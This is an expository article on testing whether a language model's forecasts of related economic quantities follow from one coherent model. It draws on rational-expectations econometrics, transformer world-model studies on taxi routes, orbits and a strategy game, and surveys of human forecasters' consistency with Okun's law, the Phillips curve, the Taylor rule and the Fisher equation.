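# Testing whether a language model's forecasts of related quantities come from one coherent model

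## What it means for forecasts to imply a single model

Economic forecasts usually come in sets. Someone deciding whether to fix a mortgage rate wants to know where inflation, unemployment and interest rates will be next year, and the three depend on one another. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when inflation is high, and higher rates tend to slow hiring. We can check whether each forecast in such a set came close to what happened, and whether all of them could have come from a single view of how the economy works. Economists have long tested households and professional forecasters for this second property, consistency. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to written prompts, now produce forecasts too, and the same tests may apply to them.

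Suppose someone asks a language model to forecast next year's US inflation, unemployment rate and central bank interest rate, each in a separate session with no access to the others, and gets 3%, 4.5% and 3.75%. An economist could have arrived at all three numbers from one story in which, say, inflation stays a little high, the central bank holds rates steady and firms hire slowly. The language model may have done something equivalent, or it may have answered each question with the kind of figure that articles on that topic tend to give. Three numbers aren't enough to tell which happened, because nearly any three sensible figures fit some story. It might be possible to tell from more answers to the same questions, asked for other horizons, from other starting points and with other news in the prompt.

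A *world model* here means one set of relations and probabilities that would yield all of a forecaster's answers, even if it is wrong about the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, instead say that a network contains a world model when some simple function turns its internal activity into a simplified state of the world. They decline to infer one from accuracy alone. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in crediting the table with a model of the game. The table would meet the definition used here, because that definition concerns only answers. This is a real limitation, but economists have accepted it since Muth (1961) proposed, in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, that firms' expectations match the predictions of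 economic theory. He added that the "scratch work of entrepreneurs" need not resemble the theory's equations at all.

A forecaster's *information state* is all the information it has been given when it makes a forecast. For a language model, that means its training plus the prompt, including any search results that software adds to it. If a search in one session returns this morning's jobs report and a search in another does not, the two forecasts may conflict even though the same world model produced both. A fair test has to hold the information state fixed or change it deliberately.

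### Four requirements

"Implying a single model" can mean more or less, depending on how much the answers have to share. In increasing order of strength:

1. Probabilistic coherence: the stated probabilities fit at least one probability distribution.
2. Accounting identities: the forecasts also respect definitions, such as the rule that nominal growth is roughly real growth plus inflation.
3. One law of motion: forecasts from different dates and for different horizons all follow from the same rule for how the economy moves from one period to the next.
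4. One causal account: the causes behind the ordinary forecasts also generate the answers about what would happen if somebody intervened, for instance by raising interest rates out of the blue.

All of these concern agreement among the answers. A forecaster can meet every one of them and still be wrong about the economy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates probabilistic coherence with an election. The probability that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote can't be lower than the probability that they win by at least 5%, since every win of the second kind is also one of the first. Forecasting systems that take each question on its own commonly give the larger win the higher probability. Coherence also requires that probabilities add up to 1 across any set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, such as an event and its opposite.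 If a forecaster breaks these rules, a bettor can combine bets against them to guarantee a gain. The size of this gain, called the *arbitrage profit*, is one measure of how incoherent the forecasts are.

Coherence constrains forecasts when the questions overlap. It places almost no limit on the three figures from the opening example, because some joint distribution of inflation, unemployment and interest rates has those averages.

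Definitions also constrain forecasts. If real output grows by 2% and prices rise by 3%, then the money value of output grows by 1.02 × 1.03 − 1, or 5.06%. A language model that forecasts 2%, 3% and 7% for these quantities in three separate sessions has contradicted itself, whatever happens to the economy. The inflation rate used must cover everything the economy produces, and it can differ from consumer price inflation, which is what most people mean by inflation. The calculation works for average forecasts but may fail for medians. If the test accounts for both points, accounting identities provide an easy and fairly safe check. Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, lists them among the few kinds of theoretical restriction that have been somewhat useful in practice.

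Neither check involves how the economy behaves over time, so a forecaster could pass both while treating inflation as very persistent in one answer and short-lived in the next.

### One law of motion

Economists commonly describe how several variables move together with a *vector autoregression*. It is a set of equations, one per variable, in which each variable's next value depends on the current values of all the variables (and sometimes on older values) plus an unpredictable shock. Take inflation $\pi$ and unemployment $u$, both measured as distances from their long-run averages, with invented numbers:

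$$\begin{pmatrix}\pi_{t+1}\\ u_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\pi_t\\ u_t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}w^{\pi}_{t+1}\\ w^{u}_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}$$

In the top row, inflation keeps 0.8 of its distance from average in the next period, and unemployment has no effect on it. In the bottom row, unemployment keeps 0.7 of its own distance from average, plus 0.1 points for each point that inflation is above its average. So if inflation is 2 points above its average and unemployment is at its average, the forecast for next period puts inflation 1.6 points above average and unemployment 0.2 points above. The shocks $w$ average zero, so they drop out of the forecast.

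*Uncovering Subjective Models from Survey Expectations* (Hou and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two such matrices. The variables really evolve according to $A$, the *actual law of motion*, while the forecaster behaves as if they evolve according to $\hat{A}$ ("A-hat"), the *perceived law of motion*. In the paper's setting, people receive only noisy signals about the state of the economy, update their estimate of it, and then apply $\hat{A}$ to get a forecast. For example, the bottom left entry might be zero in $A$ but 0.1 in a household's $\hat{A}$, so that inflation news makes the household gloomier about jobs.

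This set-up matters for testing because forecasts can move together even when the forecaster sees no link between the variables. For example, a household that reads one gloomy article about the whole economy will raise both its inflation and its unemployment forecasts. Hou and Wang distinguish this general pessimism from a perceived link with a joint-learning test, which checks whether past errors about one variable predict later errors about another.

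Without unemployment, the model has only inflation's persistence of 0.8. If inflation is 2 points above its mean, the forecast must be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points above the mean one period ahead and 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 points above it two periods ahead. Forecasts of 1.6 and then 1.5 each look reasonable alone, but they are inconsistent because the 1.6 implies a persistence of 0.8, while the 1.5 implies about 0.87, since 0.87 × 0.87 × 2 is roughly 1.5.

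A tester can ask for both forecasts many times, starting inflation at a different distance $x$ from its mean each time, and fit two equations to the answers:

$$\text{forecast for } t+1 = b_1 x, \qquad \text{forecast for } t+2 = b_2 x$$

Two equations would normally have two free coefficients, but here one parameter, the persistence, determines both, so $b_2$ must equal $b_1^2$. Economists call this a *cross-equation restriction*, a condition that links coefficients in several forecasting equations because they all depend on the same underlying parameters. The two-variable case works the same way, with the whole matrix replacing 0.8.

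A different forecaster might believe the persistence is 0.9 and answer 1.8 and 1.62. Those answers satisfy the restriction exactly, but if the true persistence is 0.8, both are too high because they come from a coherent but false model.

The restriction depends on assumptions that a tester has to defend. The 1.6 and the 1.5 are compatible if the forecaster assumes a different mean. If the tester assumes mean inflation of 3%, they correspond to forecasts of 4.6% and 4.5% from a starting rate of 5%. A forecaster who believes that inflation settles quickly at about 4.47%, with a persistence of only 0.25, would give the same forecasts. One pair of answers can't rule that out, which is why the test should use many starting points and equations with intercepts. The forecaster might also have good reason to use more than current inflation, such as last year's rate or a sales tax that takes effect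 in two years. A failed restriction is therefore evidence against a single law of motion of the assumed form, given the information in the prompt.

### Where the restrictions come from

Cross-equation restrictions entered economics through an objection to free parameters. In the 1950s Phillip Cagan and Milton Friedman modelled people's expectations as adaptive, meaning that each period people move their expectation some fraction of the way towards what just happened. The fraction was a free parameter, which the economist set to whatever fitted the data. According to QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior*, a chapter by the economist Thomas Sargent, Muth wanted to remove that freedom. He looked for the kind of process a variable must follow for the adaptive rule to be the best possible forecast of it, and found that the process then determines the fraction.

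Muth's 1961 paper applies the idea to a market in which growers must decide how much to produce one period before they sell. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much less buyers purchase as the price rises, and $\gamma$ measures how much more growers produce as the price they expect rises. Weather and other disturbances also shift the crop. If growers expect the price that the theory predicts, and if disturbances to supply are permanent, then the expected price is a weighted average of past prices. It follows from Muth's equations that the latest price gets the weight $\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$, and each older price gets $\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$ times the weight of the one after it. When $\beta$ is twice $\gamma$, the weights are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on.

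The same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ thus appear in the demand equation, the supply equation and the growers' forecasting rule. An economist who had estimated demand and supply from market data would already know how much weight growers ought to put on last season's price. If growers used a different weight, at least one of the hypothesis about expectations and the theory of the market would be wrong. *Rationality, specification tests, and macroeconomic models* emphasizes the second possibility and treats such tests as a check on whether the economist has specified the model correctly.

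With many variables and long lags, the algebra becomes unwieldy. In *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models* (1979, published in a journal in 1980), Hansen and Sargent derived a convenient formula for the restrictions in linear models, so that economists could estimate and test these models.

Rational expectations in this sense requires $\hat{A} = A$, meaning that forecasters use the true law of motion. Having a single model requires only that all the forecasts follow from one $\hat{A}$, whether or not it equals $A$. The economists' methods therefore still apply without their most controversial assumption, and they test whether a forecaster's forecasts are consistent with one another.

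### One causal account

A law of motion summarises what tends to follow what, but people who use forecasts to make decisions often need to know what would happen if they acted. High interest rates tend to accompany high inflation, because central banks raise rates in response to it. A forecaster who learns only that next year's interest rate will be 6% should therefore expect more inflation than before. If the forecaster is instead told that the central bank will raise the rate to 6% for reasons unrelated to the economy, the textbook view is that they should expect less. Both answers can come from one model, but to check that they do, the tester needs an account of which variable affects which.

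Ordinary forecasts, however many we collect, can't establish which variables cause which. Suppose surprises in inflation and in interest rates tend to arrive in the same quarter. Inflation may be pushing up interest rates, interest rates may be pushing up inflation, or an oil shock may be moving both, and each of these causal models can generate the same forecasts at every horizon. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes to change one variable. Li and colleagues, surveying what people mean by "world model", regard a probabilistic causal model as a very strong sense of the term. Muth already had a practical reason for wanting something like it in 1961, because economists often need to predict how expectations would shift when the structure of the system changes.

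Whether language models meet this requirement is an open question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how much likelier a stock market crash becomes if the Democrats win the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Causal questions, such as whether a Democratic win would itself make a crash likelier, are harder still, because a bad economy may be the reason the Democrats win. To get cases with known answers, the institute is turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

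### Accuracy is a separate matter

The usual yardstick for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $Y$, where $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - Y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

By this measure, language models have become very good. Forecasting firms usually surround a model with software that looks up information and combines several forecasts. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, filters it for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then reviews the reasoning and sets the final probability. In July 2026 this system led the main table of ForecastBench, the Forecasting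 Research Institute's running benchmark. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the rest are generated automatically from databases such as FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's collection of economic series. On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

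The change has been quick. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models and superforecasters are probably at parity for now, though the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and is down from about 20 points a year or so earlier.

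None of these scores depends on whether two answers are consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with a search tool on ForecastBench questions and added related questions, including the opposite of each original. On pairs of opposites, they measured a squared error of 0.047. If this is the average squared difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, the sum is typically off by about 22 percentage points. Part of that error may come from the search step, because the system gathers evidence separately for each question and so may have different information when it answers a question and its opposite. Even so, a user who needed both probabilities would not know which to believe.

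Forecasts can score well even when they don't fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and, in another session, gives its opposite 0.2. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, for an average of 0.025, which is excellent because lower is better. A cautious forecaster who answers 0.5 to both questions is coherent but scores 0.25, ten times as high. Changing the incoherent pair to 0.85 and 0.15 would improve its score whether or not the event happened, but only by 0.0025, a difference that would barely show in an accuracy table.

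Giacomini points out that a restriction from economic theory can improve forecasts even if it is false, because almost any restriction reduces the noise in estimating a large model. She adds that a true restriction may not improve forecasts. Many central banks maintain large models with cross-equation restrictions throughout, so that all of a model's forecasts follow from one account of the economy. In the studies she reviews, simple statistical models and surveys of forecasters have generally been more accurate than these large models.

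## Accurate predictions from a wrong map or physical law

Nobody knows an economy's true law of motion, so it is hard to tell whether an accurate economic forecaster has learned it. Computer scientists do know the rules behind street routes, planetary orbits and games. When a network trained on such data predicts well, they can work out what rules its predictions imply and compare them with the real ones.

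### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the pickup and dropoff points of Manhattan taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a line of text giving the start, the destination and the moves, such as N or SW. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models, to predict the next move without showing them the map. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

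All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal moves, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were in fact the shortest.

Legal next moves are a weak test, though. Imagine Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead, with two measures:

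- *Compression* takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and checked that the network gave every move in them more than a 1% probability after the other route. One violation fails the pair.
- *Distinction* takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network separates them, by allowing the continuations that are legal in only one of them in that one alone.

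They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one. A network with the right map would score 1 on both measures and always find another valid route to the destination.

| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
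| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random routes scores 100% on compression when the test covers only one move ahead, but 50% when it covers whole routes. Economic forecasts could similarly agree over one period but not over longer horizons.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from this network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The map still had many streets that cross over others, and some that the network labels northwest run east. To test whether occasional errors by a network with a perfect map could explain these flaws, they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate and drew that map too. It was much closer to the real Manhattan.

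Language models that answer in words had a similar problem. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people in three chairs. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it judged further statements the same way only 21% of the time. The result is old, and current models may do much better.

### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute part of this. They found that the network trained on random routes has a nearly complete map and uses it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited that activity to replace one intersection with another, the next move suited the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

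Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's illegal moves to its record of where it is. The routes used to draw the map typically start 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 for training routes. Late in a long route, the internal signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Positions at least 60 moves into a route and still 20 or more from the destination make up 5.4% of all positions in their version of the test but account for 57% of the illegal moves. When the researchers kept boosting the correct signal, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, although many failures remain.

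The reply doesn't hold for the two networks trained on shortest routes, which are the ones that collapsed after a few detours. The same method reliably locates the taxi at only 13% and 17% of intersections in those networks. Better training helps somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that the original networks went through their data only once, which is generally too little for performance to settle, and adds an objective of predicting the network's own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.56 for a network trained with that objective and 0.52 for an ordinary one of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several moves at once improves compression on shortest routes.

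Economists face the same ambiguity. In Hou and Wang's set-up, a household can forecast badly because its perceived law of motion $\hat{A}$ is wrong or because it has misjudged the current state of the economy, and the forecasts alone may look much the same in both cases. Testers of language models have an advantage because they can state current inflation and unemployment in the prompt. This leaves less room for a mistaken starting point, although the model could still misread a long prompt.

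### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

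To find out whether the network had picked up Newton's mechanics, they used an *inductive-bias probe*. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another when the data allow several. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose the state variables that the candidate world model uses. For Newton these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
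2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Train a copy of the network further on those examples and record what it predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 different invented quantities.

If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states and usually different predictions for orbits in different states. The researchers compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

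This may happen because a network that only has to predict a legal move can do so without representing the whole board. Networks trained on the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves, but in the probe they tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.458 at telling such boards apart and 0.625 at telling apart boards whose next moves differed.

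Vafa and colleagues then trained the orbit network further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes the force depend on the two masses and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They fed the network's force predictions into a *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found the correct law in all five samples.

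This is the same step as estimating $\hat{A}$ from forecasts. The tester knows the starting state $x$, records the prediction $\hat{y}$, and looks for a function $g$ from an agreed family such that $\hat{y} \approx g(x)$. In the orbit study, the family is short formulas. For an economic forecaster with a linear law of motion, the family is linear functions, $\hat{y} = \hat{A}x$, and an ordinary regression finds the matrix $\hat{A}$. In both cases, $g$ describes how the forecaster behaves, and the tester can compare it with the world's actual behavior.

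The five samples produced five different formulas, which suggests that the network had no single law for this task. If they had all produced the same wrong formula, the network would have had a coherent but false law of gravity. A regression on a language model's forecasts will always return some $\hat{A}$, even if no single $A$ underlies them, so an economist also has to check that different starting points lead to the same estimate.

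There are two reasons to be careful with the orbit result. First, the formulas describe the network after extra training on forces, which it had never predicted before, so they don't show how it predicted orbits. An economic test is more direct because it uses the forecasts themselves. Second, modest errors in the predictions could lead symbolic regression to a completely different formula. The oracle is only a partial check on this because its predictions were also much more accurate. A better comparison would add errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces, as the taxi researchers did with their routes.

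In a small test, the study also gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the test measured whether the models would apply gravity without being told it was relevant. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

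*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to the set-up. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network a separate symbol for each, with no indication that neighbouring bins are close together in space. The network only partly learned which bins were close, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't compound.

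What their network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions, which fitted ellipses as Kepler did, also forecast more accurately, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise.

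This weakens the inference from "the network doesn't use Newton's laws" to "it has no single model", since Kepler's ellipses are a coherent way to predict an undisturbed orbit. But it only partly answers the original study. All of the new orbits go round a sun of the same mass, so the force depends only on position and the network never has to infer a mass. Also, being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it.

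### Predicting what an intervention would do

An ellipse fitted to a planet's orbit can't predict what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on questions of this kind in *Freeciv*, the strategy game that the Forecasting Research Institute also uses. The benchmark has 475 game worlds, each with 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilizations that trade, fight and form alliances, and it stops each game at four points. A language model reads text reports on the game so far, then forecasts quantities such as population, infers hidden settings such as how aggressive each civilization is, and predicts what would follow from an edit to the saved game, such as the destruction of several cities.

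For the edits, the researchers run the same saved game forward with and without the change. They also run a placebo, an edit too small or too irrelevant to matter much. If $d$ is the actual effect of an edit and $\hat{d}$ is the difference between the model's forecasts with and without it, the main score is

$$\text{capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum|\hat{d}-d|}{\sum|d|}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and answering "no effect" every time scores 0.

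All eleven language models in the main panel scored below 0 in the main setting. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08, and nine of the others scored below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, with Opus 5 right 65% of the time, but they estimated its size poorly. Skill at ordinary forecasting did not guarantee skill at other tasks. For example, GLM-5.3 made the best quantity forecasts of the eleven but ranked the civilizations' hidden traits no better than chance.

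Most models also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit, which the researchers call over-reaction. Some of it may be inconsistency. Each predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers, so a model whose answers vary from run to run will appear to respond even to a placebo.

One comparison fits this reading. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a manual on the game, a programming tool and working notes. They also had it answer the questions in sequence so it could coordinate its forecasts with and without each edit. Its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and its response to placebos shrank to about a seventh of its response to real edits. The manual may account for most of the improvement, but coordinating the forecasts could also have helped. In a separate test on 30 decision points, Sol also predicted interventions best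 when it first wrote a program to simulate the game, which makes all its answers come from one explicit model.

The benchmark covers a single game, whose code the researchers changed to make personality traits matter more, and it doesn't establish that the results carry over to real economies. Chance events in the game can also unfold differently after an edit, so the researchers estimate that even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the rules would get a capture score of only about 0.39. To save money, they ran Opus 5 and Sol on a tenth of the decision points. The models' overall scores rise with their scores on real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison includes only four to six models. Newer models are improving. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 out of 100 overall on 60 decision points, compared with 29.5 for Opus 5 on its larger sample.

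### Partial world models

A network can use a world model for some of its behaviour and shortcuts for the rest. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model with exact equations but expect real networks to satisfy them only approximately. They take an approximate fit as evidence that a world model explains some of the network's behaviour. Their example is an Othello network whose internal activity reveals the board, but which also chooses moves with brittle rules of thumb. They also define a *local* world model, which works for only some inputs, and suspect that this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

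The taxi network trained on random routes fits this description well, since it has a good map but uses it less reliably on long, unusual routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the networks trained on shortest routes lack a good map but have an internal compass that points towards the destination.

This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from a few failures that a network has no world model. It is less helpful to someone who has to rely on the answers, because a driver on a detour gains little from a map that the network fails to use. Similarly, a language model's forecasts might follow one law of motion when inflation is between 1% and 4% and a very different one when it is 15%. A tester should therefore report whether the restrictions fail overall, where they fail, and by how much. The tester should also fix the ranges before seeing the answers, because almost any set of forecasts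 will look coherent if the tester can divide it into enough pieces afterwards.

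## Do human forecasters follow textbook economic relations?

Economists have no equivalent of Newton's law to compare with forecasts of inflation or unemployment. They do have a few relations that textbooks teach and past data roughly support. The simplest test of whether someone's forecasts of different variables fit together takes one of these relations, estimates it on the forecasts and compares the coefficient with the one in the data. Four relations come up repeatedly:

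- *Okun's law*: unemployment falls when the economy grows fast and rises when it grows slowly. If $\Delta U$ is the change in the unemployment rate and $\Delta Y$ is output growth, then $\Delta U = \alpha - \beta\,\Delta Y$.
- The *Phillips curve*: inflation $\pi$ runs below its expected rate $\pi^e$ when unemployment $U$ is above its natural rate $U^n$, so $\pi = \pi^e - \theta\,(U - U^n)$.
- The *Taylor rule*: the central bank sets a higher interest rate $i$ when inflation is above its target $\pi^*$ or output is above normal by some gap $y$, so $i = \rho + \phi_\pi(\pi - \pi^*) + \phi_y\,y$.
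- The *Fisher equation*: the real interest rate $r$ is roughly the stated rate minus expected inflation, so $r \approx i - \pi^e$.

For Okun's law in the United States, Arai (2020), in *The FOMC’s New Individual Economic Projections and Macroeconomic Theories*, gives textbook values of 1.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$. Growth of 3% then leaves unemployment unchanged, and growth of 1% raises it by a point. To turn the law into a test, an economist replaces the outcomes with forecasts that one person made at the same time:

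$$\Delta\hat{U} = a - b\,\Delta\hat{Y} + \text{error}$$

If $b$ comes out near 0.5, the forecasts link growth and unemployment about as strongly as the textbook does.

The Fisher equation is close to a definition, so a forecaster who violates it is making the same sort of mistake as violating an accounting identity. Okun's law, the Phillips curve and the Taylor rule hold better in some periods than others, so a forecaster may have good reason to depart from them.

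### Growth and unemployment

Professional forecasters' predictions fit Okun's law well. *Do forecasters believe in Okun's Law?* (Ball, Jalles and Loungani, 2015) examines forecasts for nine advanced countries since 1989 from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls forecasters and publishes their average. Higher growth forecasts went with forecasts of falling unemployment, and the coefficient relating the two was fairly similar to the one in the actual data.

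Ball and colleagues also looked at forecast revisions, which I think of as the harder test.

In a recession, forecasters know that growth is weak and unemployment is rising, so their forecasts of the two can be consistent even if they come from unrelated sources. Revisions show how both forecasts respond to news. When the average growth forecast rose, the average unemployment forecast tended to fall, as Okun's law predicts.

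But average forecasts can follow a textbook relation even when no individual forecaster does. If half the forecasters revised only growth and the other half revised only unemployment, the two averages would still move in opposite directions. Casey (2020), in *Do macroeconomic forecasters use macroeconomics to forecast?*, therefore examined individual forecasters in surveys of professionals in the US, the euro area and the UK between 1981 and 2017. He concluded that most of them forecast in line with Okun's law and the Phillips curve.

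Arai ran the test on members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In their projections from 2007 to 2014, each extra percentage point of growth went with 0.58 points less unemployment, and growth explained more than 70% of the variation in the unemployment projections. This coefficient was larger for forecasts within the year and settled near the textbook 0.5 at longer horizons. The Federal Reserve publishes these projections without names and reshuffles the members' identifying numbers at every meeting, so nobody can check whether a given member used the same relation from one meeting to the next.

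### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

The Phillips curve is much harder to find in forecasts. Clements (2024), in *Do professional forecasters believe in the Phillips curve?*, studied 67 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that the Philadelphia Federal Reserve runs. For each person he estimated

$$\hat{\pi}_h = c + \beta_b\,\hat{\pi}_{h-1} + \beta_f\,\hat{\pi}_{h+1} + \gamma\,\hat{u}_h$$

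where $\hat{\pi}_h$ and $\hat{u}_h$ are the person's forecasts of inflation and unemployment $h$ quarters ahead. The equation explains each quarter's inflation forecast by the inflation forecasts for the quarters on either side and by unemployment. A believer in the Phillips curve should have a negative $\gamma$.

The average $\gamma$ was −0.023 and differed significantly from zero for only 23% of the forecasters. When Clements used revisions instead, the share fell to 10%. Clements reports that Casey, using a different version of the curve, found a negative and significant coefficient for a similar share of forecasters, 32%. Casey's favourable conclusion must therefore depend on more than this one version of the curve.

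A $\gamma$ of −0.023 understates the effect of a lasting rise in unemployment, because it measures the effect of an extra point in one quarter when the inflation forecasts for the neighbouring quarters stay the same. The average weights on the neighbouring quarters sum to about 0.90, which implies that if unemployment were a point higher throughout, inflation would be lower by 0.023/(1 − 0.90), or roughly 0.23 points. Arai's estimates for the Federal Reserve's policymakers are similar, at −0.25 or −0.19 depending on the measure of inflation, although unemployment explains only 10 to 20% of the variation in their inflation projections. Some of Clements's forecasters supplied as few as 20 usable sets of forecasts, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

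The relation seems to weaken at longer horizons. When Clements estimated the equation separately for each horizon, $\gamma$ was significant for 14% of forecasters in the current quarter and 19% one quarter ahead, but only 5% three quarters ahead, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% significance level he used.

Forecasters may have good reason to leave the Phillips curve out of their forecasts. Clements mentions an argument by McLeay and Tenreyro that a central bank will try to raise inflation whenever unemployment is high. If it succeeds, the curve disappears from the data even though the mechanism behind it still operates. A forecaster who understood both the mechanism and the bank's policy would then predict steady inflation alongside high unemployment, and would fail the test.

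Policymakers' projections only partly fit the Taylor rule. In Arai's estimates for the whole sample, policymakers who projected inflation one percentage point further above its long-run rate projected an interest rate 1.9 points higher, in line with the rule. But faster projected growth went with lower projected interest rates, the opposite of what the rule implies. This may be because Arai measures the output gap as growth relative to its long-run rate. After a deep recession, an economy can grow fast while output is still far below normal, and the rule then implies low interest rates.

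### What US consumers expect

Consumers mostly answer survey questions about the economy with "up", "down" or "the same", so researchers have to check directions. Dräger, Lamla and Pfajfar (2014), in *Are Consumer Expectations Theory-Consistent?*, did this with the University of Michigan's monthly survey. They found that 50% of consumers were consistent with the Fisher equation, 46% with the Taylor rule, 34% with the Phillips curve and only 6% with all three. A later version, Dräger, Lamla and Pfajfar (2015), in *Are Survey Expectations Theory-Consistent?*, has 52% for the Fisher equation and the same figures for the rest. It also gives the rates that random answers would produce and adds professional forecasters:

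| Consistent with | Consumers | Random answers to the consumer survey | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher equation | 52% | 33% | 84% |
| Taylor rule | 46% | 41% | about 50% |
| Phillips curve | 34% | 33% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 4.6% | 31% |

If passing one check were unrelated to passing another, about 8% of consumers (0.52 × 0.46 × 0.34) would pass all three. The share would be higher if some consumers had the whole textbook model in mind and the rest were guessing, because the same people would pass every check. The actual share is 6%, which gives no sign of such a group.

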